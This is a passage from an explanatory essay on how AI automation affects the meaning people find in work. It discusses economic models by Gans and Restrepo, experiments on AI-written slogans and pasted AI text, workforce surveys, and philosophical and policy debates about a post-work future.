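The hospital also employs a clerk who codes insurance claims for $26 an hour. He values the satisfaction of doing something useful at $4 an hour and doesn't care whether the work depends on him. Suppose software could do his work for $24 too. If wages stayed as they are, a developer could charge $2 for software that replaces the clerk and nothing for software that replaces the writer. After a public demonstration, the clerk's wage is still $26 but the writer's has risen to $27, so the developer could charge more for the leaflet software. A developer who can build only one product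 would choose the leaflets, although the writer originally earned less than the clerk and found her work more meaningful.

This reversal has a limit, because a demonstration can cancel the discount that people accept for being needed but can't make meaningful work more expensive than work that means nothing. A job that gives its holder no satisfaction would pay $30, and a developer whose software did it for $24 could charge a fee of $6. The order in which developers automate tasks therefore depends on why people find them meaningful, which a survey that measures only how meaningful they are would not reveal.

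Gans also distinguishes the quality of a machine from how much the public hears about it. If better engineering cut the running cost of the leaflet software from $24 to $18, replacing the writer would be a net gain of $2 an hour, even after counting her lost satisfaction. An advertising campaign for the $24 version would persuade more writers that they were dispensable without making the leaflets any better or cheaper.

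The example also assumes that the developer can charge a fee. If several companies sold equally good software, competition would push the fee toward zero and none of them would profit from the demonstration, but the writer would still lose the satisfaction. Companies that sell general-purpose AI demonstrate their systems to win customers in every occupation, so they could do this kind of damage without targeting any particular job.

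*But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026) proposes another way that people's enjoyment of a task might lead a firm to automate it. The paper considers workers on hourly contracts who voluntarily spend extra, unpaid time on tasks they like. Suppose a firm wants a programmer to spend four hours a week polishing the look of an app, but she likes the task enough to spend six. The firm can set a minimum number of paid hours for the task, but it can't stop her from doing more. The extra hours don't save the firm money, because in the model its wage bill is the same as if it had paid for all six.

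Giving the polishing to AI ends the problem, and Gans calls this a containment motive for automation. The motive disappears if the firm can pay a salary for a complete mix of tasks. Many office workers are already salaried, but few of their contracts specify hours for each task, so it is hard to say how often the motive matters.

### Slogans with an AI label

Both models are theoretical, and how much they matter depends on how strongly people care about being needed. Nikolova and colleagues ran an experiment in early 2025 that comes close to testing this, because it changed what people believed about AI's part in the work but kept their own task the same. They told 1,511 people in the US and 2,117 in the Netherlands that many people drink too little water, and asked them to rate the same three slogans for a health campaign. They told a random half that AI-powered marketing software had written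 the slogans, and the others that a marketing professional had. Participants rated how meaningful the task was from 1 to 7, before and after doing it, and could offer a slogan of their own at the end.

The AI label lowered the meaning rating by 0.087 points, which is about 0.07 standard deviations, or 2% of the average. The effect is statistically reliable only when the two countries are combined. In the Netherlands, the label lowered the rating by an estimated 0.07 points. Doing the task lowered it by 0.47 points, nearly seven times as much, even among people who thought a professional had written the slogans.

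The label had a larger effect on effort. About 26% of participants offered a slogan, and the AI label reduced that share by 3.4 percentage points, or 13%. The drop was more than four points in the Netherlands and about half a point in the US, although the difference between the countries could be due to chance.

This looks like what Gans's model predicts, since people who learn that software can write slogans might see less point in writing one. But people who saw the AI label also rated the slogans as less creative and less persuasive, and they trusted AI less to write good ones, which should make them feel that their own contributions are needed more. Perhaps a campaign that used AI seemed less worth helping.

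An earlier experiment by Abel and Johnson, described by Nikolova and colleagues, pointed the other way. All 654 participants read the same short story by GPT-4, but some believed a person had written it. Those who knew it came from AI later transcribed about 19% more words in a task that gave them access to the ending. Only people who had chosen to continue did the transcription, so the two results aren't directly comparable. In Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, Nikolova and her co-authors note that their participants never worked with an AI system. They also suggest that small effects could add up for people who see AI's output often. But people who see it often could just as well stop noticing it.

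### Pasting the answer and working on it together

In a study published in Scientific Reports, Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin and two colleagues gave about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management writing tasks like those in their jobs. In the first task, some participants wrote without AI, some developed their ideas with an AI, and some copied and pasted what the AI produced. In the second task, everyone wrote without AI.

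People who pasted the AI's text felt nearly 20% less ownership of the result than people who wrote by hand, according to *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026). Their sense that the work was meaningful fell by nearly 10%, as did their confidence that they could do it without AI. People who collaborated with the AI gave about the same ratings as those who wrote by hand.

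The drop in ownership is unsurprising, since the researchers had told these participants to paste in text they hadn't written. It is more informative that their ratings of meaning and confidence stayed lower after they went back to writing their own text. But this was only minutes later, in a study that took under half an hour, so it doesn't show that the loss lasts until the next working day.

Pasting also raised people's ratings of how much they enjoyed the first task and how satisfied they were with the result, by up to 29% compared with writing by hand. When the people who had pasted had to write for themselves again, both ratings dropped sharply, and their satisfaction with the result ended up 21% below that of people who had written by hand all along. So a worker can enjoy a task more while finding it less meaningful, and "value to the worker" includes both enjoyment and meaning.

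Yin explained the results partly by saying that people who paste see that AI could replace them, which is close to Gans's argument. But people who collaborated with the AI also saw what it could do and reported no loss of meaning, which suggests that knowing about a capable machine isn't enough to make work feel pointless. The loss of meaning in this experiment seems to have depended on how much of the work people did themselves. Gans could reply that everyone in a 2026 study, including those who wrote by hand, already knows that chatbots can write office documents, so the comparison group had already suffered the loss he describes.

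In other experiments, too, people found less meaning in work when AI did more of it. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 408 participants, those who did a task with AI felt less meaning and ownership. The effect was weaker among people who were highly satisfied with their jobs.

After interviewing digital artists, Zhang and Amos (2026) described three ways of doing creative work to about 700 Americans across three studies: making something without AI, writing instructions for an AI to make it, and correcting what an AI had made. Participants thought both ways of working with AI would be less meaningful than making the thing themselves. Their reasons pointed to less freedom and less use of their skills, and people who work mainly out of interest reacted most strongly.

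Zhang and Amos asked people to imagine a job, and people are poor at predicting how they will feel about one after six months. Still, their result identifies a group with a lot to lose. An illustrator who spends all day correcting extra fingers in generated pictures keeps her job title and perhaps her salary, but she no longer draws. Sadeghian and colleagues (2024), who also used imagined jobs, found more meaning where people stayed involved in decisions and accountable for them than where they only monitored a system.

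In an earlier experiment, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave some of 444 professionals access to ChatGPT for realistic writing tasks. Those with access reported higher job satisfaction, but Nikolova and colleagues note that the difference had disappeared two weeks later.

### Surveys of whole workforces

Population studies, which ask people about their actual jobs, mostly find that AI makes little difference. Giuntella and colleagues used German survey data from 2000 to 2020 to compare workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI, and found no evidence that exposure had harmed workers' mental health or satisfaction (König 2025, *AI and workers wellbeing*). People who said they worked with AI did report slightly lower satisfaction with their lives and jobs. This isn't good evidence that AI made them unhappy, because unhappy workplaces might adopt more AI, or people who notice AI at work might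 be more worried about it.

The Finnish results are slightly more favorable. Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI and Worker Well-Being*, used national surveys from 2018 to 2023 and found no systematic link between the intensity of AI use and job satisfaction. People who worked with AI themselves were more engaged at work, and those who used it most were the most engaged. Again, this may be because employers offered AI to their keenest staff.

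*AI Has a Neutral or Even Positive Association with the Well-Being*, the Finnish team's summary for the research institute ETLA, reports almost the same level of fear in 2023 as in 2018 that technology might replace one's own contribution. The loss Gans describes in his model depends on people believing that a machine could do their work. If Finns had not become more worried, that loss had barely started there, and the absence of an effect on satisfaction is weak evidence of what happens once people do believe it.

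*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a study of more than 8,000 employees in the European Union, found that people with more exposure to AI at work were slightly less satisfied with their lives and felt less financially secure. Its measure of exposure includes software that assigns work and tracks employees. An average that combines a courier whose route and breaks are set by an app with an analyst who drafts with a chatbot can't show whether AI took over anyone's dull tasks.

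Workers are most positive about AI in surveys that ask them about it directly, and companies with an interest in the subject often pay for these surveys. *AI makes work more enjoyable* (Tilo, 2026) reports that ZipRecruiter, an online job marketplace, found that 52.2% of workers said AI had made their work more enjoyable. Among directors, vice presidents and other senior leaders, the figure was 76.5%. ZipRecruiter's explanation is that AI deals with long documents and emails, the kind of help the executives promise.

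The same survey found that 25.1% of workers planned to leave their jobs because of how their employer views or uses AI. That includes people who think their employer uses too little AI, and ZipRecruiter makes money when people change jobs, so the number is somewhat suspect. But 30.5% wanted their next job to involve less AI, compared with 20.4% who wanted more. ZipRecruiter also noted that meeting minutes, research summaries and first drafts used to be entry-level work. Senior people may enjoy their jobs more because AI does what they once had to wait for a junior colleague to do.

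In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), a small group of software developers rated statements about AI from 1 to 5 before taking part in a study. All of them agreed that AI helps with monotonous tasks, with an average rating of 4.50. The statement that AI makes them feel more fulfilled at work averaged 2.91, just below neutral, and ten developers disagreed with it. They seem to be glad to be rid of the boring parts without finding the remaining work more meaningful.

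### How small averages fit with larger experimental effects

Most people still spend little of their working time with AI. Nikolova and colleagues cite estimates that 43% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026, but that it was involved in only 5.2% of all working hours. If users work about as many hours as other workers, the average user spends about 12% of her working time with AI. Even if she pasted its answers every time and found that work 10% less meaningful, as in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, her work as a whole would become only about 1.2% less meaningful. Few people would notice a drop that small, which is close to the 0.9% that researchers estimated for a doubling of robots in European industries. Averaged over all workers, the drop would be about 0.5%.

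Outside experiments, people can also often choose which tasks to give AI. Anthropic's engineers mostly gave Claude work that was boring or easy to check, and someone who uses AI to fill in a pointless form loses little meaning by it. Experimenters assign tasks and methods at random, so they measure what would happen if people had no choice. Their results may apply better to a call center where management has installed an AI system than to an office where people use a chatbot when they want to. *AI in the Workplace* (2026), which examines decent and meaningful work in several fields, also advises designers to respect what workers in each field value instead of using one approach everywhere.

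The studies also measure different feelings. Most of the population studies measure satisfaction with a whole job, including pay, colleagues and the commute, while the experiments measure how meaningful people found a task they had just finished. Enjoyment and meaning moved in opposite directions in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, so ZipRecruiter's 52.2% could be accurate even if the same people found their work less meaningful. Respondents asked whether AI had made work more enjoyable probably compared it with doing the same work by hand, which they may have liked less after using AI, as the pasters did.

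The time AI saves could also make a job more enjoyable without making it more meaningful. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that workers who saved more time did not report larger increases in output, so it looked for benefits in leisure and more fulfilling work instead.

None of this accounts for the loss in Gans's model, which doesn't depend on how many hours people spend with AI. A translator who never uses AI can still feel replaceable. Comparing AI users with non-users would miss the loss if both groups know what AI can do. The German comparison of occupations could in principle detect it, but its data end two years before ChatGPT's release. A better test would show randomly chosen workers a convincing demonstration of AI doing their job, change nothing else about their work, and ask them some months later how they feel about the job and what wage would make them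 leave.

One paper seemed to provide the strongest workplace evidence that AI takes away the part of a job people love. In late 2024, a doctoral student at MIT reported that a large company had introduced an AI tool to more than 1,000 materials scientists, one group at a time. According to the paper, the tool took over much of the work of coming up with ideas, and the scientists discovered far more materials. The paper also reported that 82% of them were less satisfied with their work, a figure writers still quote.

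In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The 82% figure is therefore not even rough evidence for or against the idea that scientists would mind losing the creative part of their work. Nobody has yet followed a large group of scientists through such a change and published data that others trust.

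## What work would be left to people, and whether that would be a loss

Most workers still use AI for only a small part of their jobs, so we can't learn from today's workplaces what people would do if AI could do everything. Restrepo (2025) studies that question with a mathematical model in *We Won’t be Missed* and concludes that AI would take over all the work that economic growth depends on and might leave people some of the rest. This is close to the reverse of the promise that AI takes the least valuable tasks first. Restrepo has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

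### Bottleneck work and supplementary work

Restrepo assumes that developers achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means that they know how to do each kind of useful work with a finite amount of computing power (compute), including physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines. He also assumes that the world's compute grows without limit. Even then, automating everything may not be worthwhile, because compute used to make pots can't run power stations at the same time.

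He divides work by whether economic growth needs it. Bottleneck work has to keep expanding for the economy to keep growing. If people did a fixed amount of it while everything else expanded, the value of one more unit would rise without limit. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, and its price won't rise beyond a certain point.

Restrepo's possible examples of bottleneck work include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, advancing science, logistics and national security. For supplementary work, he suggests arts and crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support, judicial work and academic economics. He argues that people might value all of this supplementary work without seeing a smaller supply of it as a crisis. The boundary between the two kinds of work, he says, will depend on what future people want and what problems they face.

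Restrepo proves that AI eventually does all kinds of bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work. Suppose people run all the power stations, which is bottleneck work, and make all the pottery, which is supplementary, while AI does everything else. As compute grows, AI produces more of everything else, which takes more and more electricity. The price of electricity rises until it exceeds the cost of having AI run power stations, and AI starts to run them. Richer people may want more pots too, but they can buy other things instead. The price of a pot may therefore stop rising before it covers the compute needed to make one, in which case potters keep their work.

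Restrepo explains that people and AI can't keep specializing as trading countries do, with people doing whichever essential work they are relatively good at. The amount of work people can do is fixed, so the economy would soon need more of that work than they could do. People can still do bottleneck work alongside AI. For example, an engineer could work at a power station full of AI systems, and her pay would reflect the compute she saved.

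### What the remaining work would pay

In the model, the cost of compute puts a ceiling on pay. Suppose AI needs 500 units of compute to match an hour of a potter's work, and each unit could produce 8 cents' worth of something else. Automating an hour of pottery then costs $40. If there are enough potters to satisfy buyers at $25 an hour, potters earn $25 and AI makes no pots. If demand grows until an hour's pottery is worth $40, AI starts making pots too, and its output stops potters' pay from rising further. The economy could become a thousand times larger and a potter would still earn no more than $40 an hour in today's money. Like the cleaners in Acemoglu and Loebbing's model, the potters keep their work because they cost no more than the AI that could replace them.

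Because pay has a ceiling while output keeps growing, workers' share of national income falls toward zero and almost all income goes to the owners of compute. Restrepo suggests sharing this income through a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource like land and distributing the returns.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before AGI. A small group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what people used to produce. If the economy already uses everyone where they add the most, this move can't raise total output, so the workers must have been adding, and earning, at least as much where they were. The argument holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, since people in an AI-free zone would also need land and energy. It also covers only total pay, so some workers can lose a lot. People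 with a rare skill that an essential job requires earn extra because they are scarce, and they lose that extra pay when AI learns their last remaining task.

The order in which AI takes over tasks depends on what is scarce, not on how much people enjoy the tasks. If compute is scarce, AI first takes over the tasks in each occupation that need the least compute, and wages change gradually. If knowledge of how to automate tasks is scarce, AI takes over each task as soon as developers work out how, and wages can rise or fall suddenly. People whose tasks AI can't yet do may then temporarily earn much higher wages. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, compares them to workers building data centers, who earn about 32% more than construction workers elsewhere.

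### Whether people would keep the most rewarding work

Restrepo suggests that hospitality, live performance and entertainment could go on offering "familiar and meaningful work". Zhou, Davies and colleagues, in *What Makes Work Meaningful?*, provide a way to check this, using a 2024 survey of 5,465 UK workers. The workers rated how often their job gave them the feeling of a job well done, of doing useful work and of belonging, from 1 for never to 5 for always. These are the results closest to some of Restrepo's examples:

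| Work | Restrepo's category | How meaningful UK workers found the nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Sheltering people | Bottleneck | Construction: among the highest-scoring industries |
| Logistics and delivery | Bottleneck | Transport and storage: among the lowest-scoring industries |
| Hospitality | Supplementary | Accommodation and food: among the lowest-scoring industries |
| Customer support | Supplementary | Sales and customer service: among the lowest-scoring occupations |

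If Restrepo's examples are right, AI would take over construction work, which builders find meaningful, and delivery work, which people find less meaningful. People might keep jobs in hotels and call centers. Crafts are a better example of rewarding work that might survive, since skilled trades had the second-highest score among occupations, although that group also includes electricians. How meaningful a kind of work feels seems to have little to do with whether growth depends on it.

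The sense of meaning was closely linked to how managers treat people, as in the EU survey that Soffia and colleagues analyzed. It had a correlation of 0.5 with support from managers, 0.4 with the chance to use one's skills, and only 0.03 with pay. A hotel job under a good manager could therefore be much more rewarding than the average hotel job.

People may lose much of the work in literature and design. Supplementary work stays with people only if they cost less than the compute that could replace them, and chatbots already write fluent text with little compute. If AI needed five units of compute instead of 500 to match an hour of a copywriter's work, the ceiling on her pay would fall from $40 an hour to 40 cents. Even if growth doesn't depend on novels, AI could write most of them unless readers care that a person wrote them.

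### When buyers want a person

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, that no amount of compute can substitute for a person in some kinds of work. Their example is sport. People watch it for human struggle, achievement and connection, so sprinters still have work even though a motorcycle is faster.

Restrepo expects that enough compute will make up for AI's lack of a "human touch". He imagines an AI therapist that is as skilled as the world's best, knows its patient perfectly, and is never tired or busy, and he asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. The argument is persuasive where people mainly want a result, such as recovery from an illness, but much less so for athletes or live musicians, because a person's effort is part of what the audience pays for.

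The disagreement matters for pay. If buyers would pay $15 more for an hour's worth of pottery they knew a person had made, the ceiling on the potter's pay would rise from $40 to $55. If they refused machine-made pots altogether, compute would no longer limit potters' pay, which could rise as their customers grew richer. Thompson and colleagues note that people shift their spending toward health care, education and entertainment as their incomes rise. Restrepo's model rules out such shifts because it assumes that doubling all the work done exactly doubles the benefit to consumers.

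How many people could earn a living from this demand depends on the work. Sport needs few athletes because millions can watch the same one, while a cook or a teacher serves only a few people at a time, so those jobs could employ more people.

In the slogan experiment by Nikolova and colleagues, people rated identical slogans as less creative and less persuasive if they believed that AI had written them. This suggests that some customers care who made a product. But the raters weren't spending money, so their ratings are weak evidence that they would pay more for human work. Buyers would also need to know who did the work. Diners can see their waiter, but readers have to trust a label, and anyone selling cheap AI-written novels would have a reason to fake it.

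Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers would gain from AGI. Restrepo compares a fully automated economy with one that has no automation, but workers might still lose in moving from today's partly automated economy. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. Owners of AI companies might also gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work is worth.

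They also argue that full automation may be a long way off, because some abilities take enormous amounts of compute. One of their examples is ARC-AGI-2, a test of applying unfamiliar rules. In 2025 the best AI scored 16% on it and the average person scored 62%, but newer models have since scored far above 16%.

### How many people would give up their jobs

In the UK survey, nearly 70% of workers said they felt they had done their job well always or most of the time, and about three-quarters felt they did useful work. 5% rarely or never felt their work was useful, close to the 4.8% that Soffia and colleagues found across the EU. The economist David Spencer, in *Envisioning the Future of Work*, warns that such answers depend on expectations. A worker might call a bad job meaningful because she compares it with unemployment.

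Another way to measure what people would lose is to ask what it would take for them to leave. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, put this question to workers in a survey of 8,234 adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India, carried out in June and July 2026 with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works. Jacobs also grouped 6,224 workers by what they valued most about working, and asked what they would do if they had a guaranteed income but could no longer do their job:

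| What the worker values most | Share of workers | What most of them would do |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contributing to society | 33% | Volunteer or care for others (57%) |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | Enjoy leisure or travel (79%) |
| Community | 23% | Volunteer or care for others (51%) |
| Status | 17% | Find other work or start a business (55%) |

These groups were spread fairly evenly across income levels and between white-collar and blue-collar workers, so attachment to work isn't limited to the well paid. But the table probably exaggerates how many people put other things ahead of pay. About 2,000 of the workers gave their top score to two or three motives, and Jacobs broke each tie in favor of the motive that fewer people rate so highly. Someone who called both pay and purpose "very important" therefore counted as motivated by purpose.

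Most workers would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary. One in five would stay even if offered 120% of their salary, and this share was about the same for people on low, middle and high incomes. Jacobs concludes that a basic income might be necessary after large job losses but might not make up for everything else people get from work.

This conclusion fits the one in five better than it fits the typical worker. In Jacobs's theory, the income a person needs to leave her job is her salary plus the money value of any other benefits she couldn't get outside the job. Someone who earns $50,000 and would leave only for $60,000 values those benefits at $10,000. The median worker in the purpose group, however, would leave for 80% of her salary. At $50,000, she would give up $10,000 a year to stop working, so by Jacobs's formula she expects to gain more from her free time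 than she would lose in meaning. The median was 70% for those who valued pay most and 60% for those who valued status, many of whom planned to find other work.

Workers who thought AI was more likely to automate their job would accept somewhat less money to leave it. This fits Gans's idea that people get less satisfaction from work once they feel replaceable. People who expect to lose their salary soon may also settle for less, and Jacobs notes that the data can't show what causes the link. The Indian results also need caution, because 77% of that sample had a degree.

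Lottery winners face a real version of this choice. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026, also at Google DeepMind) reviews studies of people who don't work or don't need to. In studies from the US and Sweden, 85–89% of lottery winners kept working. This differs from Jacobs's result, perhaps because winners who keep working earn wages on top of the prize, whereas Jacobs's respondents had to choose between their job and the guaranteed income. Wages can't be the whole explanation, though, because the average prize in one US study was $7.2 million. Many Swedish winners used the money to take a few weeks' unpaid leave or work shorter hours.

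People may also want everyone to have the chance to work, whatever they would do themselves. Time (2026) reported that 52% of more than 1,000 people in 60 countries would rather live in a world with guaranteed jobs, while 39% preferred guaranteed incomes. The wording of such questions matters. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes a similar choice in which the guaranteed jobs came with shorter hours and better conditions, so people who chose them may have wanted a better job than the one they have.

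### Whether people could find meaning elsewhere

Some philosophers think the loss of paid work would be serious even if everyone had enough money. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, cites Kim and Scheller-Wolf's argument that jobs give people the organizations and equipment they need to contribute to society. A retired engineer can volunteer, for example, but she can't build a bridge by herself. The philosopher Santiago Mejia argues that Western societies are organized around work, so people who lost it would struggle to make sense of what a good life is. Restrepo argues that work has given people the sense that others would miss their contribution. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in an economy with AGI "we would not be missed".

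Losing a job can do great harm, even in a country with a generous welfare state. Chan and colleagues describe a study of plant closures in Denmark, where workers' risk of death was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher 20 years later. Unemployed people's day-to-day mood is often no worse than that of people with jobs, because they spend more time on leisure, but they are much less satisfied with their lives.

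Susskind (2023) argues in *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* that the link between work and meaning depends on time and place. Plato and Aristotle thought manual work made a man unfit to be a citizen. In a recent survey of 17 advanced economies, only 25% of adults mentioned their occupation when asked what gave their life meaning. Many people find meaning in unpaid care, volunteering and hobbies, and Susskind suggests that more would do so if work didn't fill most of their adult lives.

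The philosopher John Danaher thinks paid work is bad for people overall because it is hierarchical and allows them little freedom. He argues that people could pursue excellence, community and status in their own time if they didn't have to earn a living.

Retirees provide some support for this view. More than 90% of US retirees are satisfied with their lives, according to Chan and colleagues, and volunteering for as little as an hour a week is associated with better health and a stronger sense of purpose. Choice seems crucial, however. The 20–30% of people who feel they were forced to retire suffer a decline in well-being more like that of the unemployed.

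Scripter argues that although there are good sources of meaning outside work, they would not make up for its loss. One reason is that in a society that treats a job as proof of worth, people without one may come to see themselves as failures. The other is that people build commitments and identities over many years, so a new activity may be valuable in general without being valuable to them. For example, if self-driving trucks replaced truckers who had built their lives around trucking, an excellent local choir might not console them. Scripter limits the argument to the period when some people have lost their jobs and others still have them, and accepts that people can form new identities, though some never will.

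Chan and colleagues mention that when unemployed people reach retirement age, their well-being can improve even if their income and daily routine don't change. This helps to separate the two reasons, because reaching that age changes what other people expect of them but doesn't give them new commitments. The finding suggests that much of the harm of unemployment comes from social expectations, which supports Scripter's first reason and Susskind's view that the link with work can change. It is weaker evidence about the truckers, because people who have been out of work for years may already have let go of their old identity.

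Supporters of a "post-work" future think losing paid work would be a gain. Spencer describes writers such as Paul Mason, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who see work under capitalism as mostly meaningless because owners control it and use technology to exploit workers. They want to speed up automation, shorten the working week and support everyone with a basic income, until society no longer depends on wages. They would see AI taking over essential work as a success, provided AI's owners didn't keep the proceeds.

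Spencer thinks these writers are wrong to treat all work as meaningless, since many people find theirs rewarding. He also criticizes economists such as Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who oppose a basic income because people need work, for overlooking how much workers would gain from more free time. Spencer wants technology to make work both shorter and better, an aim he traces to Karl Marx and William Morris. His position fits the survey evidence better than either extreme. Most people find some meaning in their jobs, but most would also leave for a secure income, and the Swedish lottery winners who could afford to stop working often worked less instead.

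### Steering AI toward the tasks people don't want

In a 2023 book that Spencer discusses, Acemoglu and Johnson argue that companies focus too much on using AI to replace and monitor workers, and that governments should redirect it toward helping them. They propose more training, stronger safety nets, new forms of worker organization and breaking up the largest technology companies. Spencer would go further and give workers ownership and direct control of the technology. These proposals are meant to improve jobs in general, and would steer AI toward unwanted tasks only if workers used their influence that way.

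A government could target unwanted tasks more directly with a subsidy. In the earlier example, a hospital saved $32 a shift by automating the work on test results that a nurse enjoyed, and $28 by automating the charting she disliked. A subsidy of a little over $4 a shift for charting software would lead the hospital to automate charting instead. But officials would have to know which tasks nurses dislike, and workers in the same occupation often disagree about that. The nurses on each ward could choose the tasks instead of officials.

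The evidence on giving workers a say is indirect. In the UK survey, 52% of the workers most involved in their organization's decisions always felt that they did useful work, compared with 28% of those least involved. That may only be because better employers offer both useful work and a say. In the experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, the chance to advise on a new technology didn't make workers more positive about it. Both results are about how workers feel, so neither shows that giving them more say would change which tasks employers automate.

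Governments can also provide work directly. Chan and colleagues cite research on the Civilian Conservation Corps, which gave young American men conservation jobs during the Great Depression. Taking part was associated with about one more year of life and 4.6% higher lifetime earnings. A guaranteed job may provide some benefits that a guaranteed income can't, although a program for unemployed young men in the 1930s may not show what would suit a 50-year-old translator.

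Spencer doubts that governments will adopt even Acemoglu and Johnson's proposals, because politics tends to protect companies' power to decide how they use technology. Susskind notes that many liberals believe the state should stay neutral about what makes a life good, and that subsidizing meaningful jobs seems to favor people who find meaning in work over those who find it in their families or hobbies. But he also argues that neutrality becomes hard to maintain if the labor market no longer offers enough work for people to choose from.

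If Restrepo's model is roughly right, the effect on growth of protecting work from AI would depend on the kind of work. A country could reserve pottery or live music for people and its economy could keep growing, because growth doesn't depend on them. But reserving scientific research for people would eventually slow growth, even if scientists love the work.
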